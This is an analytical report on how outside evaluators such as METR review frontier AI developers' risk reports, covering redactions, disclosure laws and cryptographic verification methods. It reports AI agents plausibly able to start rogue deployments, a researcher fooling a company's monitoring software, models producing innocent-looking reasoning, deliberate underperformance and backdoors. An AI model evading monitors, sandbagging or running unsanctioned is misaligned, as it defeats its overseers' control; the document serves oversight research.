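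The only cuts material to METR's assessment concerned how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between an earlier model and Opus 4, and between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details but recommended summarising them. The final version therefore states that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods as well as more computing power. METR could not directly verify the estimate, so readers had to rely on METR's trust in Anthropic on this point.

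The most useful result of METR's access was unrelated to redactions. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, because a model that learns to produce innocent-looking reasoning is harder to monitor. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Comparing the redacted and unredacted reports would not have revealed the mistake, because it was in both.

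METR published the checklist of assumptions it had asked Anthropic to confirm, whereas OpenAI had approved the GPT-5 report only with some of the checklist's wording removed. Anthropic's answers stayed private, but METR got permission to test them by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

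The review assessed Anthropic's secrecy, but a non-disclosure agreement required it to go through Anthropic's own publication review. Anthropic made no changes.

### Wrong labels and missing evidence

METR's *Updates* lists four more reviews by November 2026, all of them of Anthropic's reports. The table shows how the terms changed.

| METR's review | What METR read | Anthropic's power over the review | Cuts to the review |
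|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | both versions, and answers to its questions | review before publication | none |
| March 2026 | complete version, and answers to its questions | redaction and veto | one minor point reworded |
| May 2026 | supplementary evidence and earlier material | redaction and veto | none |
| October 2026 | internal version only | redaction and veto | none |
| November 2026 | private version and extensive internal data | redaction of non-public information | METR describes any that mattered |

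The March review covered a report on Claude Opus 4.6 with five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. Anthropic attributed four of them to "intellectual property protection". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that one of these four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic gave "public safety reasons" for the fifth redaction, and METR would have added "operational security". METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and tell the public little about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside.

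These corrections are small, but a reader who sees only a footnote cannot make them. They also show that METR read the passages closely enough to disagree about the labels. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included other information that it had shared privately but left out of both versions.

Omissions of this kind mattered more in the May review. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concerns the claim that Opus 4.6 could not automate research well enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any particular redactions in that section. But the section relied heavily on evidence that the public could not see, chiefly a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published that evidence.

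Anthropic had written that none of the 16 respondents believed the model met the danger threshold, roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first given answers that suggested a higher risk, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. METR learned that one of the five never directly answered the question. It proposed a more accurate summary, saying that one person had not answered and the other 15 put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50%. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text.

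The lowest answer on the form was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box. METR did not think Anthropic's report had established that the risk was very low, and agreed with that conclusion only because of outside evidence, such as its own tests and the months the model had been in public use. Reviewers who checked only the redactions would not have found any of this, because the misleading sentence was in the public text.

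Anthropic could have vetoed either of these reviews. But it had allowed METR to say publicly during the work that it was reviewing the reports, so outsiders could have noticed if a review never appeared. This gave Anthropic more reason not to use its veto. METR said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions.

The next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), used only Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic again had a veto and made no redactions. After Anthropic's announcement about deeper access for independent evaluators, the reviewers expected different terms in future.

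### The heavy redactions of November 2026

METR published two documents on 5 November 2026 under terms closer to what it wanted. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, says that recent changes to the company's safety policy covered redaction and transparency, among other subjects. The report's private and public versions still gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

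Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the company's report. In the public version, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its work a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording is consistent with 1.97, but many readers would have imagined a lower number.

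The other document was METR's own study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The study opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

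Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason covers both Anthropic's own interest in keeping competitors from profiting from the information and everyone's interest in avoiding faster progress across the industry, the hazard that worried MIRI. Both concerns would lead Anthropic to cut the same passages, so an outsider cannot tell which weighed more.

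METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. A second outside opinion is most valuable in such cases, but nobody else can form one without the evidence. In the 2025 review, the cuts were small and few of them affected the conclusions. METR's rights improved in the year between the two reviews, but the public received less of the evidence behind METR's main finding, most likely because deeper access gave METR more information worth protecting.

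### How METR wrote the Frontier Risk Report

METR used a different arrangement for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote the report, and each company controlled only the release of its own non-public facts. The report assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

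As METR describes it, the process had five steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could ask METR to remove a fact or make it anonymous.
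4. METR wrote the public report, combining the approved information with its own tests and public sources.
5. METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication. They could comment but could not block the report, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

A company had to approve individual facts for release before it saw the public conclusions, so it could not base its approval on whether the conclusions were flattering. It could still guess from the private report how METR would interpret a fact.

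METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. The finding was uncomfortable for all four companies, and none of them could veto it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that broader analysis and deeper access let METR put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. It also describes how a METR researcher who spent time inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. Anthropic allowed METR to publish this too, although the result would have been much worse for the company if METR had not also found that current models would struggle to do the same.

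The report begins with a redaction summary statement, which describes how much the missing material matters. METR declared that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can learn from such a statement, but not from a black bar, whether someone who read the hidden text would have reached a different conclusion without it. METR has also used such a statement for bad news, disclosing in the November assessment that most of the best evidence was missing.

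The statement depends on METR's judgement of what is important. METR admits that the companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not mention each cut because these details did not seem relevant enough to its conclusions. Readers who might weigh the evidence differently cannot know what the details were.

METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected the design of the pilot and many smaller decisions. It said it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, so it let some pass that it might have disputed. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so the report is little help to a customer or regulator who wants to know which of the four has the weakest safeguards.

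Leaving out a weakly supported claim is normal editorial practice. But METR had a reason to apply this standard more strictly to criticism than to praise, and readers cannot tell whether it did.

### What a silent exit does to the results

The most serious limit was that any company could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved the release of any non-public information. METR offered this right to persuade companies to join a process nobody had tried before. Four companies appear in the report, but the public can't tell whether a fifth joined and then withdrew.

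This could distort the results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that evaluators assess 100 companies and 20 have a bad result. Half of those 20 withdraw, and so do 5% of the other 80, for unrelated reasons such as lack of staff time.

| | Bad result | No bad result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Withdrew | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Reported | 10 | 76 | 86 |

Readers see 10 bad results among 86 companies, or about 12%, when the true share is 20%. Every published result is accurate, and the overall picture is still wrong. If *b* is the true share of bad results, and *w* and *v* are the shares of companies with and without a bad result that withdraw, the share that readers see is

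*b*(1 − *w*) / [*b*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *v*)]

The distortion comes from the difference between the two withdrawal rates, *w* and *v*. If 5% of each group withdrew, bad results would still make up 20% of what readers see. If nine in ten companies with a bad result withdrew, that share would fall below 3%.

Publishing the number of withdrawals would repair much of the damage. Readers who knew that 14 companies had left could work out that between 10 and 24 of the original 100 had a bad result. Publishing the names would help more. Because 10 of the 14 companies that left (71%) had a bad result, leaving would look suspicious, and a company with a good result would have a strong reason to stay.

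METR could announce the participants at the start, much as Anthropic let METR announce the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. But a company unsure of its result might then refuse to begin, and METR would learn nothing about it. If companies can leave silently, METR sees some of the evidence before a company leaves, and the company receives METR's criticism. That may have been a reasonable trade-off for a first pilot. Allowing silent exits is harder to justify once companies know what the process involves, and harder still if governments start to rely on the results.

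### What the law lets a developer remove

All of these arrangements depend on a company's consent, but laws in California, New York and the European Union now require some developers to report on risk. Each law has its own rules about what the public version may leave out.

California's SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and, with each new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted text for five years.

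Nobody in the state government automatically receives that text. The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and could presumably demand the full version in an investigation. But an investigator first needs a reason to suspect wrongdoing. The law protects certain employees who report violations, who may be best placed to notice a false justification.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state's public records law does not apply to these summaries, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. The office has to consider trade secrets and security before it passes incident reports to other parts of government.

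New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature originally passed would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law closely. The amended version uses essentially the same grounds for redaction and the same five-year rule as California's law, and appears to have dropped the officials' right to see the less redacted protocol. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

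The European Union gives the public fewer rights but gives its officials more. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and show it to the European AI Office on request. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the accompanying Code of Practice also agree to give the office a full report on the risks of each of their most advanced models by about the time of release. They may redact this report only if national security law requires it.

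The public version can be much less detailed. Signatories promise to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the most serious risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. The code doesn't require them to mark or explain each omission.

Article 78 of the AI Act, which also binds the Commission's outside evaluators, lets officials request only the data they strictly need. They must keep it secure and confidential, and delete it when they no longer need it. This secrecy makes it easier for companies to hand over complete reports. It also means that an official who finds a bad result in the full text may not simply publish it, although the Commission can order a developer to act. Since August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

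| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted reasons for public redactions | trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | essentially the same | sensitive commercial information, protection of safeguards |
| Duty to explain redactions publicly | yes, as far as the reason allows | yes, as far as the reason allows | no |
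| Duty to keep the full text | five years | five years | ten years after release, under the code |
| Who receives the full text without asking | nobody | apparently nobody | the AI Office, from companies that sign the code |
| Officials' duty of secrecy | internal-risk summaries exempt from public records requests | similar to California's | Article 78 |

Suppose a developer removes three passages from a risk report it has to publish. One describes how the developer filters training data, another describes an unfixed gap in its monitoring software, and the last records that several of its safety staff disagreed with the decision to release the model.

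Under California's rules, the developer could probably justify the first cut as a trade secret and the second as cybersecurity. It has no obvious ground for the third, because embarrassment is not a permitted reason. But if it called all three "trade secrets", the public could not tell that one of the labels was false. The distinction METR drew in March between intellectual property and merely commercially sensitive information could also matter, because California permits redactions for trade secrets, and not everything a company would rather keep from its competitors qualifies as one.

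If the developer had signed the code, the AI Office in Europe would read all three passages and could question the release decision. The public might get a summary that omits the disagreement. An outside reviewer with METR's access could catch the false label in either place, and could report it if the agreement allowed. The three checks work best together because the law sets a standard, the official can compel disclosure, and the reviewer can tell the public whether the developer met the standard.

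It is unclear whether any authority has yet challenged a redaction. New York's authority cannot do so until 2027. California's redaction rules apply only to documents that developers publish to comply with the law, not to an independent evaluator's report. The rules therefore did not require Anthropic to justify its cuts to METR's November assessment, and officials who wanted the missing evidence had to ask for it.

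Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, did so on 27 November. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December that the material was too commercially sensitive to share with the committee. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

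Her letter gives a good reason not to publish the evidence but does not explain why a committee could not read it in private. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, made this point the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. Commons committees can formally order people to produce documents but have few practical ways to punish a refusal.

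## Ways to let outsiders check a withheld result

Several methods can let outsiders check part of a result without seeing the sensitive material, even when a company refuses to share its evidence, as Anthropic did with Byrne's committee. Outsiders still have to take something on trust with each method.

### Hash commitments

A hash function is a public formula that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. To commit to a withheld text *m*, an author picks a long random number *r* and publishes only

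c = H(m, r)

where H is the hash function and c is the commitment.

The commitment hides the text because nobody knows a practical way to run a good hash function backwards. Without the random number, an outsider could guess a text, hash it and compare the results. If *m* were just a score out of ten, this would take at most eleven guesses. The random number prevents this because the outsider would have to guess it too.

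To swap the text later, the author would have to find a different text with the same hash. For a 224-bit hash, finding any two texts that share a hash should take about 2^112 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

Suppose the evaluator in the imagined cyberattack test finishes the report on 1 March, before anyone has patched the software flaw.

1. The evaluator hashes the report together with a random number and posts the result on 1 March.
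2. Outsiders save a copy of the hash, which tells them nothing about the report.
3. The software's maker patches the flaw in May.
4. The evaluator publishes the report and the random number.
5. Anyone can hash the two and compare the result with the saved copy. If the evaluator had changed "seven tries out of ten" to "three", the strings would not match.

This proves that the report existed by 1 March, but not that it is true, because an evaluator could also commit to an invented score. An evaluator could also commit to two reports with opposite conclusions and open only the convenient one, so outsiders need a complete list of commitments, including unopened ones.

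Anthropic used this method in April 2026 for software flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that they could describe very few of the flaws because more than 99% were still unpatched. They instead published 15 hashes of bug reports and working attacks, including one for a flaw in an unnamed virtual machine monitor, the kind of software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart. They acknowledge in a footnote that the hashed files "could be empty", but they promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

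Anthropic opened a public ledger of such hashes in May, and it listed 7,349 entries by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Once Anthropic releases the document behind an entry, anyone can download it, hash it and compare the result with the ledger (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). The document includes the location of the flaw, instructions for reproducing it and ratings of its severity. The listed contents do not include a random number to stop people from guessing the document and checking their guess against the hash, but this matters little because nobody could guess such a long document word for word.

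The dates in the ledger are less reliable. They come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash, so outsiders can rely only on the date of a copy saved by someone outside Anthropic. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security firm VulnCheck, found that Anthropic had updated the ledger only in bulk. It also counted 245 withdrawn entries and 202 for flaws that had been fixed. Withdrawn hashes stay on the list, but if Anthropic withdraws an entry before opening it, outsiders never learn what it contained.

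A hash commitment proves what severity rating Claude gave a flaw, but not that the rating was right. In Garrity's comparison of flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. The proof shows that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Existing software can produce such proofs for much more complicated programs by turning every step into mathematical relationships that a reader's computer can check.

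Google used one in March 2026 to support a warning about elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies and many other systems and which a large enough quantum computer could break. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) estimated that an attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), about a twentieth of the earlier figure. The estimate depended on a new circuit, or list of operations for the computer to carry out. Google withheld the circuit because replacing the cryptography will take a long time. But it also did not want to publish the estimate without evidence, since unsupported claims could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies.

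The technical paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), describes how the proof worked:

1. Google committed to the secret circuit by publishing its hash.
2. A public program took the circuit as its input and generated about 9,000 random tests from the circuit's own data, which made it hard for Google to choose easy ones.
3. The program checked that the circuit did one calculation correctly in every test. This calculation, called point addition, is the most expensive part of the attack.
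4. The program also checked that the circuit was no larger than Google said.
5. Google published a proof that the program had run and the circuit had passed.

A circuit that failed on even 1% of inputs would have had practically no chance of passing every test. Outsiders therefore learned that Google had a working circuit of the stated size. They could check the public argument from point addition to the whole attack, but they had to judge Google's assumptions about future hardware for themselves.

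They also had to trust the checking program, which turned out to have bugs. Within three weeks, Trail of Bits had used the bugs to forge a proof that a circuit needed fewer qubits than Google's and no Toffoli gates, the operations that take most of the running time. The circuit actually used nearly six million Toffoli gates. Google fixed the program, and the bugs didn't affect Google's scientific claims. Trail of Bits concluded that these proofs move trust from scientific experts to software and cryptography. It could find the bugs only because Google had published the program.

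The secret lasted about two months. On 1 June the French researcher André Schrottenloher released *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), which openly describes circuits that need similar resources. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) admitted that the Google team's earlier papers already contained the key technique. He also gave three reasons to expect such secrets to fail or backfire: announcing a hidden solution draws people to the problem, reveals that a solution exists, and shows criminals whom to threaten for it. The first two are what Bostrom calls an attention hazard and an idea hazard.

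Later events supported him. Google's smallest circuit used 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. By September, an open contest described in *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) had produced one with 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million gates. Gidney now thinks researchers should simply publish. But the main technique in this case was already public, so a result further from published work might stay secret longer.

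In principle, a developer could use the same method to prove that a hidden model answered 62% of a hidden set of questions correctly. The computing required is a serious obstacle, because producing a proof takes far more computing than running the program, and a large language model performs billions of operations for every word it generates.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. It allows an evaluator to run a secret test on a company's secret model. Before sending anything, both sides ask for an attestation, a hardware-signed record of exactly which software is running. If the record matches the software they approved, the company sends the model and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and erases the rest. The company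 therefore cannot log the test session or train on the questions, and the evaluator never holds a copy of the model.

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran a trial evaluation in a secure enclave with AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's model and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the data, AISI and Anthropic reviewed and approved the code, and the enclave ran it.

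The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, but moving the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Most of the time was spent reaching agreement, even though the test was tiny and nothing was at stake. The pilot also showed the researcher the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

A test with real secrets followed in August 2026. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an outside evaluator, each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. The evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and Google could not see the prompts or the responses. Google DeepMind (2026) presented the method as a way to prevent models from being exposed to test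 questions in advance. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a small model that Google had already released, so a leak would have harmed the company less than a leak of an unreleased flagship model.

Both sides still have to trust the hardware. Trask and colleagues list several kinds of past attacks on enclaves, and warn that a large model running on many chips could leak information through the timing of messages between them. The evaluator also has to trust that the company supplied the model it intends to release, rather than a safer version. A hash of the model's weights could confirm this only if somebody could also inspect the company's servers after the release.

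The public gains less than the two parties, because it still sees only a score on questions it cannot read. Enclaves also seem better suited to benchmarks than to red-teaming, because both sides must approve the code in advance and a red-teamer chooses each prompt after reading the previous answer.

### Timed release and expert panels

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual practice of warning a software maker before publishing a flaw, sets a deadline for the fix. The maker therefore cannot ignore the warning indefinitely, and outsiders know when they will be able to check the claim. Babbush and Neven describe this approach as a compromise between people who would never publish flaws and people who would publish them at once. An international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, covers the practice.

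Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a normal limit of 90 days after a flaw is reported. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. If Anthropic reported a flaw on 1 March and the patch came out on the last day of the limit, 30 May, Anthropic would publish the details on 14 July.

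Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, notes that the policy also allows 14-day extensions and broader exceptions, and that another passage promises details as soon as a patch exists. In June he found ten flaws that were past the 90-day limit and still secret. By November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws but knew of patches for only 629, about 12%. When AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, outsiders must wait longer to check the findings unless the company publishes details of unpatched flaws, which puts users at risk.

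A panel of experts can assess a finding before its release. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards meant to withstand quantum computers. It had shared the results two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes the group as a newly formed panel of 21 experts.

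CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out the same day as the papers. It explains that the new quantum attack matters mainly in theory. Larger keys would add much less security than experts had believed, but against the current standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. CIRG expects the attack to improve. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and developing alternatives based on different mathematics.

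Readers who could not follow the papers had a specialist verdict right away, which other specialists could check against the papers. During the two weeks of secrecy, people speculated for days about a "bombshell" in encryption, according to Newsroom America.

Outsiders had much less information about a separate set of discoveries made public the same week. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the new US standards. Both companies had told the US government and were consulting it on what to disclose and when. The NSA had referred to the discoveries on 2 December, when it advised an immediate move to the new standards. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reports that Amazon, Apple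 and other companies joined the NSA's call. Britain's cybersecurity agency also said that the discoveries were separate from the lattice papers, according to The Record, a security news site.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the weaknesses are serious. Two rival companies separately found weaknesses, and both now plan to replace their own cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. They would have little reason to do that for a trivial finding. But outsiders cannot tell how many resources an attack would take, or whether the two companies found the same weakness.

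Secrecy is easy to defend here because replacing the affected cryptography will take a long time. But by Gidney's argument, other researchers already know from the announcement that there is something to find. Publishing a hash of each finding would reveal nothing more, and would later show what each company knew in December. A panel allowed to say how severe the findings are would tell the public more.

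### Which claims each method can support

The table applies these methods to claims from the imagined cyberattack test.

| Claim | Most suitable method | What outsiders still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator knew about the flaw on 1 March | hash commitment | the date on somebody else's copy of the hash |
| The model's code exploits the flaw | zero-knowledge proof | the program that checks the code |
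| The model succeeded in seven tries out of ten | secure enclave | the hardware, the choice of model and the evaluator's report |
| The flaw is serious and the patch works | expert panel, then timed release | the panel, until publication |
| The model poses low risk | none of them alone | the choice of evidence and the reasoning from it |

Unlike the others, the last claim is a judgment rather than the result of a calculation. It depends on which attackers the evaluator considered, how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, how well the safeguards will hold up, and how much expected harm counts as "low". An outsider could therefore reject a report's conclusion even after confirming every score in it.

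Anthropic's survey of 16 employees shows the limits of hashes and enclaves. A hash would have preserved the misleading summary exactly as Anthropic wrote it. An enclave could have counted the answers correctly without revealing that "<50% chance" was the lowest option on the form. METR found these problems by examining the evidence and asking about it.

An expert panel comes closest to checking a judgement about risk, because its members can question the reasoning. But CIRG only had to say whether one attack threatened two published standards, and Anthropic released the papers for anyone to check. A panel judging an unreleased model would need the company's internal evidence and the right to publish its disagreements even when that evidence stays secret.

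## What openness and discretion each gain and cost

An evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model usually has to promise some secrecy, while one who promises nothing often sees only what any customer sees. Many people conclude that evaluators must choose between credibility and access. The argument has three premises:

- Discretion wins access: companies and governments show more to people who will keep it to themselves.
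- Access improves findings: an evaluator who sees more makes fewer mistakes.
- Secrecy lowers credibility: outsiders are less likely to believe a result they cannot check, and have less reason to.

If all three are true, evaluators can improve their evidence only by making it harder for anyone else to believe.

### Does discretion win access?

Two cases from METR fit this premise, and its record is the best test because the same organisation has worked under very different terms. METR says its report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. When METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without the developers' help, it needed nobody's approval but had only public material to work with.

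According to METR, the Frontier Risk Report project gave it more direct access to non-public information than earlier evaluations had, and more editorial independence. Anthropic's terms changed in a similar way in November 2026, when it gave METR extensive internal data and kept no veto, although it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

"Discretion" can thus mean keeping a company's technical facts secret, or letting the company decide whether a conclusion is published. The companies in these cases always kept control over their facts, but they gave up control over METR's conclusions in two of the projects where METR had the most access. METR made other concessions in the Frontier Risk Report, such as letting companies drop out without the public being told, and a less established evaluator might not get such good terms. Comparing more evaluators would help, but *Frontier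 AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), notes that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

The government institutes are also evidence against a strict trade-off between publishing and access. AISI and CAISI have both had early access to models from leading American developers. AISI publishes scores for named American models, whereas CAISI published few even before the reported halt. Developers have not cut AISI off for publishing, perhaps because a government is harder to refuse than a nonprofit.

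A company can also reward discretion without writing it into a contract. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI helps an applicant get into its access programmes. Applicants without connections may never hear back. This impression comes from informal discussions, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, some critics lose access before anyone negotiates a publication clause.

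### What deeper access lets an evaluator find

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for deeper access. At the time, outside audits of closed models consisted mostly of sending queries and reading the answers. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible queries, so the results depend on which ones they think of. They also cannot tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

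Even a limited view of a model's internals can make testing much easier. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who can only read answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the tester can also look up the probability the model assigns to each word of that answer, they can multiply those probabilities to get the answer's probability directly.

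With full access, testers can calculate which changes to a request are most likely to defeat a safeguard, and can train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data, source code and the company's own test results. They point out that testers can run many of these analyses through an interface while the model stays on the company's servers, which reduces the risk of theft.

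Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model, information about it and time into three levels:

- Access Level 1 (AL1) gives testers queries only, but includes versions without refusal training, filters they can switch off, and the raw chain of thought. They also get basic facts about the training data and safeguards. They will probably find only obvious weaknesses, which may be enough for a minor update.
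- AL2 adds further training on the testers' own data, word probabilities, the responses of safety filters, and a detailed description of the company's tests. Testers can estimate capabilities more accurately and attack safeguards more precisely. This suits a model that is much more capable than the last one.
- AL3 adds the model's full internals, a breakdown of its training data and complete internal test reports. It gives testers the best chance of catching a model that underperforms on purpose, and suits cases where the decision to release depends on the result.

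AL1 and AL2 call for at least 20 business days, and AL3 for more. Outside evaluators have had a week or less with some Claude models. In that time, testers can rarely build new tests or repeat failed ones, and they may not finish reading the documents. More of one kind of access does not always make up for a lack of another. For instance, testers who query a model will find it very hard to detect a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour), even if they have the full training data.

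The evidence for full access comes from models that anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed model. The documented gains have come from more limited access. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and caught many cases of cheating. It also uncovered Anthropic's mistake about training in 2025 without needing to see the models' internals.

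Black-box testing also has advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit because it shows how a system would behave in practice and works on any type of model. Google went further in 2021, telling the European Union that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Longpre and colleagues list many weaknesses that outside researchers found in released systems. Some safeguards failed in languages with little training data, and others disappeared when researchers used a company's own service to train its model further.

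How much access matters therefore depends on the claim. One working attack proves that a safeguard can fail, no matter how the tester found it. A claim that a model cannot do something dangerous is much harder to support, because the testers may not have tried hard enough or the model may have hidden its ability. Deep access is most valuable for supporting reassuring conclusions, which companies have little reason to block. A publication clause matters most when an evaluator sets out to support such a conclusion and finds a danger instead.

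### Does secrecy lower credibility?

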